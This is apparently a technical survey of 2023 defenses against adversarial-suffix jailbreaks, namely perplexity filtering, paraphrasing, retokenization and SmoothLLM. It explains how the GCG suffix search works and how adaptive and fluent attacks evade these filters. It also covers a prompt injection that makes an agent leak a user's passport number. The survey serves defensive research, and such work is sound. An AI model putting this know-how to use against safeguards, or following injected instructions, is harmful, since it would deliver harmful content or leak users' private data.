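# Perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check: the 2023 defenses against adversarial-suffix jailbreaks

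## Adversarial suffixes and how defenses against them are tested

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request so that a chatbot answers it instead of refusing. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that finds such strings automatically, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They showed that the strings worked on several commercial chatbots. Within three months, other researchers had proposed three defenses that act on the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Perplexity filtering rejects a prompt whose text looks too improbable. SmoothLLM sends randomly altered copies of the prompt to the model and takes a vote over the answers. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt and uses a classifier, called a safety filter, to label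 what remains as harmful or safe.

### Tokens, refusals and GCG

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

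Models learn these probabilities from very large collections of internet text, a good deal of it objectionable. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The model then usually responds to such requests with a refusal, a short message saying that it cannot help. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained model give the harmful response anyway. Before GCG, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. Automated search had done poorly because text is discrete. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and measure the effect, but it cannot make a similarly small change to a word.

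GCG relies on an observation that hand-written jailbreaks had already exploited. Once a model has begun its answer by agreeing and restating the request, it tends to carry on and comply. The attack therefore fixes a compliant opening *y* as its target and looks for the suffix *s* that makes this opening as likely as possible, which means minimizing the loss

L(*s*) = −log p(*y* | request, *s*).

Each step of the search starts with the gradient of this loss, which estimates how much the loss would fall if each token in the suffix were replaced with another. The estimate is rough, so the algorithm uses it only to shortlist replacements for each position. It then picks several hundred single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. A standard run tunes a suffix of 20 tokens over 500 steps. Chao, Debenedetti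 and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark of jailbreak attacks and defenses, put the number of model queries at about 256,000 for each request attacked. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than comparable attacks on image classifiers.

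To measure the attack, Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a set of roughly 500 short harmful requests (the published file has 520), alongside a second set of harmful strings for the model to reproduce exactly. When GCG tuned a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, it succeeded on 99 with the open model Vicuna-7B and on 56 with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix tuned on 25 requests at once also succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2.

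The commercial results drew the most attention, because nobody outside the companies could compute gradients for those models. Zou and colleagues tuned suffixes on open models and submitted them unchanged to the commercial ones. They tested 388 requests and counted a request as jailbroken if any of four suffixes worked. They reported success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66.0% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. The researchers suspected that transfer to the GPT models was so high because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

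Later studies reported lower success rates. When Chao and colleagues transferred GCG suffixes from Vicuna to newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the success rates were 47% and 4%, respectively. They used one suffix per request, and attributed GCG's generally lower scores in their benchmark to harder requests and stricter scoring. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B directly and succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench requests. But their runs used less than a tenth of the usual number of candidate evaluations, so the full attack might well succeed more often.

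Each of the three defenses relies on a different property of the prompts GCG produces. GCG's loss does not reward readable text, so the suffix comes out as gibberish that a language model rates as highly improbable, and a perplexity filter can check for that. The search also tunes one exact sequence of tokens, so small random changes to the characters usually spoil the suffix, which is the premise of SmoothLLM. Erase-and-check relies on GCG leaving the harmful request unchanged and altering only what comes after it, so deleting enough from the end leaves the plain request. These properties need not hold for other attacks, and a semantic jailbreak, which persuades or rewords in fluent language, may have none of them.

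### What counts as a successful attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the model produces the harmful response. A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides whether each response qualifies. Many studies of GCG have used string matching, which searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it also counts confused, off-topic or useless answers as jailbreaks.

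Chao and colleagues compared six judges with human labels. Three experts labeled 200 jailbreak prompts with their responses, along with 100 benign examples chosen to resemble harmful ones. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time, and their majority vote served as the correct label.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Harmless responses counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
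|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

String matching did little better than chance, and nearly all its mistakes inflated the attack success rate. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, missed most of the real jailbreaks, so a defense scored with it would look much better than it was. The same attack can therefore have very different measured success rates depending on the scoring method. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on AdvBench against a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and measured a success rate of 93.3% with string matching and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge. On GPT-OSS-20B they had to abandon string matching because the model seldom uses the stock refusal phrases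 even when it declines.

Even the better judges may be unreliable on the responses that an ASR counts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five attack methods, including GCG, and found that the judges performed only slightly better than chance. The sample contained only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. It excluded plain refusals, which are easy to score, so the result does not contradict the 90% in the table. The result does matter for published success rates, because an ASR is a count of flagged responses and many of these turned out to be harmless. In one comparison, an attack that tries many variants ranked first by the usual count and last after correction for false alarms. ASRs from different papers should be compared only if the papers used the same judge.

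### What the attacker knows

A success rate also depends on what the attacker is allowed to know and do. In the white-box setting, the attacker has access to the model's parameters, its gradients and every part of the defense. Jain and colleagues argued that this setting is only an aspirational standard for chatbots and proposed focusing on the gray-box setting, in which key parts, such as the parameters of the model or the filter, stay secret. They reasoned that companies do keep these parts secret, and that an attacker who holds an open model's parameters can train the refusals away without needing a suffix.

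A transfer attack is the easiest test to run. The researcher finds suffixes on an undefended model, submits them unchanged to the defended one and counts how many still work. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the defense to search for prompts that beat it. Suppose a defense strips every exclamation mark from the prompt. Old suffixes that contain exclamation marks stop working, so the attack success rate in a transfer test drops. An attacker who knows the rule searches over the remaining characters and succeeds almost as often as before. For this reason, Chao and colleagues treat a transfer result as only a lower bound on what the strongest attack could achieve.

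Researchers disagree about how much computing power to grant the attacker. Jain and colleagues capped it at the budget of the original GCG experiments and argued that a defense has value if it greatly increases the computation an attack requires. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set no such limit. They made the usual assumption in computer security that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, and they did not regard a defense as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in a day. Increasing the computation required may be enough for a service that wants to discourage casual misuse, but a claim that a defense is robust has to meet the stricter standard of Nasr and colleagues.

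### The lesson from image classifiers

Much of this thinking comes from a decade of work on adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person notices nothing but a classifier gives the wrong label. Many defenses passed their developers' tests and then failed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) broke all ten of the detection methods it tested. The detectors looked for properties that seemed intrinsic to adversarial images, but an attacker could make adversarial images without those properties. A perplexity filter relies on the same kind of assumption about text.

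A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making gradients useless, for instance by transforming the image at random before classifying it. This stalls the attacker's search, but the adversarial images still exist. Averaging the gradient over many random transformations was enough to make the search work again. The researchers circumvented six of the seven defenses completely and one in part.

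Researchers responded by testing defenses against adaptive attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such testing, called resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". But adaptive tests can be weak too. By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with one, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The original tests had often reused attacks made for earlier defenses. Little has improved since then. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no image defense yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

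In 2023 it was unclear whether the same would happen with text. Jain and colleagues thought that simple defenses might hold up better for language models, because searching over discrete tokens is slow and takes a lot of compute. Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient search over text is unreliable, but they see this as a reason to distrust the tests, since withstanding GCG is little evidence that a defense works if GCG is a weak attack. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents can now devise stronger GCG-type algorithms on their own, and it proposes such attacks as the minimum test for any new defense.

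### *The Attacker Moves Second*

This argument led to the largest retest of language-model defenses so far. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and smaller organizations, released it in October 2025 and published it at USENIX Security 2026, a computer-security conference. They retested twelve recent defenses of four kinds: protective instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate filter models, and schemes that depend on a secret the attacker does not have. Most of the original papers had reported an ASR near zero.

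For each defense, the team picked the attack they expected to work best. Some attacks used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from the defended system's responses, and others used an evolutionary search in which a language model proposed the variations. The team used gradient search on only one defense. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, and the human contestants beat every challenge. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, so the high success rates are not due to a lenient judge. Two defenses that had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, failed 71% of the time.

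Perplexity filtering, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check were not among the twelve defenses. Ten of the twelve address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, deal mainly with jailbreaks, and reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against them in 98% and 100% of cases. The four filter models are the most similar to the 2023 defenses because they are classifiers like the one inside erase-and-check, but none of them deletes parts of the prompt and checks again. The 90% figure therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the three 2023 defenses. The criticism of testing does apply to them wherever a low ASR comes from GCG suffixes that nobody had adapted to the defense.

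## Perplexity filtering, paraphrasing and retokenization

A perplexity filter scores each prompt before the chatbot answers. Two papers tested such filters in August and September 2023. One of them also tested three other simple defenses: rewriting the prompt, splitting its tokens differently, and further safety training.

### How the filter works

For a prompt X with |X| tokens, the filter rejects X if

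−(1/|X|) Σ log p(x_i | earlier tokens) > T.

Each term in the sum is close to zero if the language model gave the token a probability near 1, and large if the probability was near 0. The left side is the average of these terms, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. The defender chooses the threshold T. An average of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. An average of 9 gives a perplexity of about 8,100.

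Because the filter averages over the whole prompt, an attacker could get a suffix past it by padding the request with ordinary text. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens of ordinary text with an average negative log-likelihood of 3, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of 9. The overall average is (200 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 220 = 3.55, a perplexity of about 35. Plenty of harmless prompts score that high, so a threshold that allows them would also allow this one.

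The windowed version of the filter avoids this problem by cutting the prompt into consecutive chunks of, say, 10 tokens, averaging within each chunk, and rejecting the prompt if any chunk's average is over the threshold. In the example, the last two chunks contain only suffix tokens and average 9, however much text comes before them. A shorter suffix is harder to catch, because a chunk with five suffix tokens and five ordinary ones averages only 6.

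### Attacks caught and ordinary prompts rejected

Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the filter on five open chatbots with six or seven billion parameters, and each model computed the perplexity of its own prompts. They set T at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so every harmful request without a suffix passed. The filter was meant only to detect the suffix, and refusing the request was left to the model. The attacks used GCG suffixes tuned on two of the models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacks on ChatGLM and none on the other four models, and the windowed filter let through none. The whole-prompt average was enough because AdvBench requests are short and contain little ordinary text to dilute the suffix.

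The filters also rejected many harmless prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for comparing chatbots, the whole-prompt filter rejected an average of 6.3% of prompts and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed filter's rejection rate ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.1% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues called such losses untenable. They suggested using a high score to trigger a further check, or to help find users who attack the service repeatedly, instead of rejecting the prompt.

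Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, looked more closely at the false alarms by using GPT-2, a small, old language model, to score about 1,400 prompts produced by GCG and some 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or a language other than English. A short text gives the model little context for predicting the next token, so its perplexity tends to be high.

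Length therefore helps separate the two groups. A GCG prompt is fairly long because it contains a full request plus a suffix, whereas the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were mostly very short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on only perplexity and length in tokens. They scored it with F2, a measure that gives more weight to missed attacks than to false alarms. The classifier scored 94.2% on the test set, compared with 87.2% for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks.

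It also missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people. Those prompts were in fluent English and had about the same perplexity as other user prompts. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the two kinds of prompts overlap completely in perplexity, the only property the filter measures.

### Attacking the filter directly

Catching old suffixes is the easy test. Jain and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which GCG had to make the model comply and keep the perplexity low at the same time. They replaced the attack's loss with a weighted sum,

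L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_ppl,

where L_target rewards a compliant opening, L_ppl penalizes improbable text, and α sets the balance between them.

The optimizer could not achieve both low perplexity and a successful jailbreak. As α rose, the success rate quickly fell to that of a harmful request with no suffix. At the largest α for which the attack still had any effect, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. By contrast, Jain and colleagues would expect an optimizer attacking an image classifier to satisfy such a combined objective quickly.

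In their own tests, though, shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of attacks that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. If the two outcomes were independent, about one attempt in six would have both passed the filter and jailbroken the model. Such an attack is far from reliable, but an attacker can try many times, and this was only the first adaptive attack anyone had tried on the filter.

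### Computation as the limit on the attacker

How much this result matters depends on how much computation the attacker is allowed. Jain and colleagues set a cap of 513,000 model evaluations. They argued that the usual limit in image research, on how visible the change may be, makes little sense for a chatbot, because nobody inspects the prompts and so an attack does not have to be invisible. A limit on length would hardly restrict the attacker either, because modern models accept such long inputs.

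This limit also restricts the suffix indirectly. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible suffixes, but the attacker can still test only the same number of them, so a longer suffix is not necessarily better.

The argument depends on text optimizers staying slow and weak. Jain and colleagues acknowledged this and said the most important open question was whether someone would develop much better ones. If that happened, they expected the security of language models to look more like that of image classifiers.

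### Paraphrasing, retokenization and adversarial training

A filter can only accept or reject a prompt, but paraphrasing uses a second language model to rewrite it. The chatbot receives only the rewritten version, which is meant to preserve the request but not the suffix. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the rewriting. Retokenization is a milder change that keeps the text and alters only how the tokenizer splits it. A tokenizer normally builds long tokens by merging short ones. If it skips some of these merges at random, "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing", and a suffix that GCG tuned as one exact sequence of tokens may stop working.

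The table gives attack success rates for both defenses. Jain and colleagues measured some of the baselines twice, with slightly different results.

| Model | Plain request | With GCG suffix | Suffix, paraphrased | Suffix, retokenized | Plain request, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5–6% | 79% | 5% | 52% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 95–96% | 33% | 52% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
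| Falcon-7B | 78% | 70% | not tested | 78% | 73% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It helped Alpaca only slightly, because Alpaca complies with nearly every harmful request even without a suffix. That small improvement came from GPT-3.5, the paraphrasing model, which sometimes refused to rewrite a harmful prompt. An attacker therefore also has to get past the paraphrasing model's safety training.

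Paraphrasing worsened the chatbots' answers to ordinary instructions. Scores on AlpacaEval fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. In a few cases GPT-3.5 answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and the chatbot then received that answer as its prompt. Jain and colleagues therefore thought paraphrasing was most practical for prompts that a filter had already flagged. If the filter flagged a harmless prompt, the user would then get a somewhat worse answer instead of no answer.

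Paraphrasing also looked easier to beat than the filter. An attacker who knows the rewriting model can find a suffix that works on the chatbot, then search for text that the rewriting model will turn into that suffix. Jain and colleagues tested the second step with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the rewriter and used GCG to find an input that made it return a chosen ten-token string exactly. They expected the attack to be much harder if the rewriting model stayed secret.

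Retokenization was less effective. It roughly halved the success rate on Guanaco and cut it by a third on Vicuna, but did not help Falcon. It also raised Vicuna's compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%, because the model had learned to refuse requests in their usual tokenization and that training carried over imperfectly to unusual splits. Vicuna's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.4 to 47.6. An adaptive attack using only strings that the tokenizer could not split further did no better on Vicuna or Guanaco than the original suffixes, but this was a weak test because Jain and colleagues tuned those strings with the defense switched off. A stronger test would average over many random splits during the search, as Athalye and colleagues did with random image transformations.

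The last of these baselines, adversarial training, trains the model on attacks so that it learns to refuse them. It is the standard defense for image classifiers, because an attack on one takes only a few gradient steps to make. A GCG suffix can take hours, so Jain and colleagues used human-written harmful prompts instead. Further training on these prompts lowered Alpaca's compliance with plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but only from 96% to 95% when the requests had a GCG suffix. When they also trained the model away from harmful answers, it began repeating the same word and became unusable.

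### Fluent attacks

Attacks that produced readable text soon followed. In October 2023, two groups independently published methods called AutoDAN. One evolves whole prompts, and the other picks tokens from left to right so that the text stays fluent.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used the left-to-right method to test perplexity filtering on agents, which are language models that can operate tools such as email. The attacks were prompt injections, which succeed if the agent carries out the hidden instruction, so no judge had to rate how harmful a text was. Following Jain and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through every injected instruction that had no suffix. The filter caught 65% of attacks with ordinary GCG strings, but only 1% of those with fluent strings.

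The researchers also carried out the two-step attack on paraphrasing that Jain and colleagues had outlined. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against two agents with the defense in place.

| Defense | Agent | GCG string, not adapted | Adapted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
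| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The rates for Llama-3 are more informative, because the hidden instructions worked on that agent only 9% of the time without any added string or defense. However, Zhan and colleagues assumed full access to the agent and the defense, the white-box setting that Jain and colleagues considered too demanding.

Keeping the perplexity filter secret would not have helped much in a test that Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 2.0. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes attacks that tried to make the model leak a user's passport number through a calendar entry. The researchers set the perplexity threshold to reject 1% of harmless material. They then reused attacks developed against the undefended model, without adapting them to the filter, and the best one still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the three attack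 methods write natural language, so their perplexity was not unusual. Paraphrasing was only marginally successful in the same test.

### Does the filter still cost the attacker anything?

A filter that attackers can beat may still slow them down or make their attacks less effective. To measure this, Boreiko and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, required every attack to pass a perplexity filter and compared how much computation the attacks used. They calculated perplexity with an N-gram model, which estimates the probability of a token by counting how often it follows the few tokens before it in a collection of a trillion tokens of text. They chose this over a chatbot because scores from different chatbots are not comparable and are hard to explain. With the N-gram model, anyone can look up which combination of tokens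 was too rare when a prompt fails.

They then adapted well-known attacks to this filter. Success rates against modern safety-trained models were lower than earlier papers had reported, so the filter did weaken the attacks. But attacks that search token by token, as GCG does, still clearly outperformed attacks in which a language model writes the prompt. This undercuts the 2023 conclusion that token-by-token search cannot find text that is both effective and probable. The successful prompts still relied on rare pairs of tokens, including some typical of computer code or Reddit posts. A defender could set a stricter threshold to exclude them, but people who write code or post on Reddit use those pairs too. Unlike a language model, an N-gram filter checks only neighboring tokens, so a text can pass without making sense as a whole.

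Other attacks get past a perplexity filter with almost no loss of success. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) built suffixes from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability. They tested them on 13 open models behind a filter with a threshold of 1,000, which Alon and Kamfonas had found best, and counted a request as jailbroken if any of eight suffixes worked. The filter cut GCG's average success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%, but theirs only from 76.9% to 76.0%. The threshold was so specific to GCG that it barely affected even suffixes made with random characters, whose success rate fell from 54.4% to 52.7%.

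Li and Liu found all eight suffixes with about 125 times less computation than a single GCG search takes. Jain and colleagues had hoped that a filter would force attackers to use more computation, but an attacker can now avoid the filter while using less. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, however, the suffixes worked only 5.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than a simple baseline without them. A safety filter that checked the model's answers also reduced the success rate from 76.9% to 17.5%, a far larger reduction than the perplexity filter achieved.

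*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports a similar result for whole prompts. Its attack prompts, generated by a language model, had about the same perplexity as ordinary user prompts. With 100 attempts per request, they jailbroke GPT-5 on 53% of requests, compared with 4% for GCG suffixes transferred from an open model. Whether better methods for finding attack prompts would arrive was an open question in 2023. They have since arrived, and some of the best produce text that a perplexity filter would have no basis for rejecting.

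An attacker may not need an algorithm. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 semantic jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and ran them against six open models. The perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 recorded tests. This is partly a matter of definition, since they counted a jailbreak as semantic only if its perplexity was in the normal range. But nobody had tuned these prompts to get past a filter, and they passed because they were written in ordinary language.

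## SmoothLLM: random character changes and a vote

SmoothLLM exploits the fragility of GCG suffixes. Robey, Wong and colleagues found in *SmoothLLM* (2023) that randomly changing about 10% of a suffix's characters usually stops it from working. The defense changes characters throughout the prompt, so it doesn't need to detect a suffix or find where it starts.

### How the defense works

SmoothLLM has two settings, the number of copies N and the percentage of characters to change, q. It handles each prompt as follows:

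1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Have a judge label each response as a jailbreak or not.
5. If more than half the responses are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the others at random.

SmoothLLM can change a prompt in three ways. A swap replaces characters at random positions with random characters, an insertion adds a random character after each chosen position, and a patch replaces one unbroken run of characters. With swaps at q = 10%, "please describe the water cycle" might reach the model as "pleaKe describe t%e water cy7le". A chatbot can usually still follow a request changed this much, but an adversarial suffix with as many changes usually stops working.

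For GCG, Robey and colleagues used string matching as the judge, so the vote depends on whether the model refused each copy. A harmless prompt gets through because the model answers most of the copies. Because SmoothLLM needs N model runs and a judge of their outputs, it is not purely an input filter. The judge's mistakes affect both what the user receives and the measured success rate.

The copies can run at the same time, so the delay is small. On Vicuna, a prompt took 3.7 seconds with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. The computation still grows in proportion to N. Robey and colleagues considered this a small amount, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to make a suffix and SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to defend against it. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, although these numbers give four to five. The comparison also favors the defense because it leaves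 out that an attacker may reuse one suffix on many requests, while SmoothLLM needs N queries for every prompt, including the harmless ones that make up most of the traffic.

### The certificate

Let α be the chance that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. SmoothLLM alters each copy independently, so the number of failures follows the same distribution as the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The defense succeeds if at least half the copies fail, which happens with probability

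Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

With ten copies, the defense succeeds with probability 0.9999 when α = 0.9, 0.83 when α = 0.6, and only 0.37 when α = 0.4. Voting helps only if the attack already fails on each copy with probability above about 0.42. This threshold is below one-half because a five-to-five tie counts as a success for the defense.

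Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derived a simpler rule that applies to any defense of this type. To keep the chance of failure below δ, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

For ten copies and a 5% chance of failure, the rule requires α to be at least 0.89, although the exact formula shows that 0.70 is enough.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is k-unstable. This means that the jailbreak always works if fewer than k characters of the suffix change and always fails if k or more do. α is then the chance that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix. For a prompt of m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, swaps change M = ⌊qm⌋ positions, and

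α = Σ from i = k to min(M, m_S) of [C(m_S, i) C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] β_i.

The bracketed term is the chance that exactly i of the chosen positions fall in the suffix. β_i is the chance that at least k of those i characters change, since a random replacement occasionally matches the original. The formula in *SmoothLLM* mistakenly has C(M, i) instead of C(m_S, i). With one chosen position, it would give a 1 in 168 chance of hitting a 96-character suffix in a 168-character prompt, when the correct chance is 96 in 168.

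Those lengths are the averages for the GCG prompts that the researchers made for Llama 2. The corrected formula then gives these values of α:

| q | Characters changed | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 16 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

If k is 8 and the defense uses ten copies, raising q from 5% to 10% increases its probability of success from almost zero to 0.99. But the defender does not know an attack's k in advance, and the guarantee holds only for suffixes that satisfy the assumption.

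### How suffixes actually fail

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption by changing more and more characters in the attack strings and measuring how often the jailbreaks still worked. If every suffix were k-unstable, the attack success rate would reach zero once enough characters had changed. Instead it fell quickly at first and then leveled off. For GCG on Llama 2 with i characters swapped, the fitted curve was

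ASR(i) ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

This gives about 4% after six changes and never less than 1.3%. With patches the minimum is higher, at 4.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. Each swap has some chance of changing one, whereas a patch may miss them all.

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, after k or more of its characters are changed, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. α is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance that k or more changes land in the suffix. In their example, a 240-character prompt has a 100-character suffix, q is 10%, k is 6 and ε is 0.05. The chance that at least six changes land in the suffix is 0.98, so α is at least 0.93.

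The original assumption mainly overstates the protection, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra call it "overly conservative". It assumes a suffix never works after k or more changes, which makes α too high. Below k changes it understates the protection, because it treats every suffix as fully effective when even one change may have broken it. Their basic bound corrects the overstatement but keeps the assumption about fewer than k changes as a worst case. A tighter version uses the fitted curve for those copies instead.

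The new certificate also has limits. The curves average over many attack prompts, so the floor may come from a few unusually sturdy ones, each with an α too low for voting to stop it. The floor also depends partly on how the judge handles each model's responses. Most importantly, Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt the suffix to the defense. They estimate ε from existing attacks, so it could be much too low for suffixes designed to survive random changes.

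### Results against GCG and PAIR

In tests by Robey and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests with Vicuna-13B and 51% with Llama-2-7B when there was no defense. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used swaps and more than six copies of each prompt. It did the same for suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM-2 and two versions of Claude, though some of these rates were already low, such as 1.6% for Claude 2.

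For the main comparison across models, the researchers tried a range of N and q and reported the best combination for each model. A defender who must choose these settings in advance might do worse. With only two copies and q = 10%, swaps still left the attack with a 13.9% success rate on Vicuna. With two copies, the attack wins the vote only if it succeeds on both, so it must have succeeded on a single altered copy at least that often.

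With four copies or fewer, changing q = 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than changing a smaller share. The models often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and string matching counted these replies as jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues concluded that q must be low enough to keep the request readable.

SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), an attack in which one language model writes a persuasive prompt and revises it based on the target's responses. PAIR's prompts are fluent text with no adversarial suffix to disrupt, and a few typos seldom change their meaning. With ten copies and q = 5%, PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. Kumarappan and Mehrotra later found that as they changed more characters, PAIR's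 success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and leveled off at a higher value.

The researchers described SmoothLLM more modestly in 2025 than in 2023. In the 2023 abstract, they called it the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaks, and claimed attack success rates below one percentage point, no unnecessary conservatism and provable guarantees. In the abstract of the journal version, *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2025), they call it "an algorithm" that offers "improved robustness" against four attacks, with a "small, though non-negligible" loss of performance on ordinary prompts. They do not mention the guarantees there, but still claim that SmoothLLM resists adaptive GCG attacks.

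### The cost to ordinary prompts

SmoothLLM returns an answer to a damaged copy of the user's prompt, which makes the answer worse. Robey and colleagues measured this on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. With patches, q = 5% and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With swaps, which gave the best protection, it fell to 64.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so swaps removed almost half of the model's advantage over chance. On OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 33.8% to about 25%, which is no better than guessing.

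The researchers also tried treating a prompt as a jailbreak only if the judge labels all N responses that way. Combined with answering the original prompt in some cases, this restored performance on an instruction-following test to the undefended level. Protection stayed about the same, with PAIR succeeding on 43% of requests with Vicuna instead of 47%. However, in the published description, the defense answers the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak, which for a GCG attack would mean running the model on the intact suffix. The reported results make more sense if the defense answers the original prompt only when the model was willing to answer all the copies. Lin and colleagues use a similar rule in their defense, but require only a simple majority.

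Another way to preserve quality is to alter the prompt without garbling it. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, including Robey, 2024) keeps the copies and the vote but replaces the random character changes with seven kinds of rewriting: correcting the spelling, changing the tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing and reformatting. The model does the rewriting itself, so each copy needs two runs, one to rewrite it and one to answer it.

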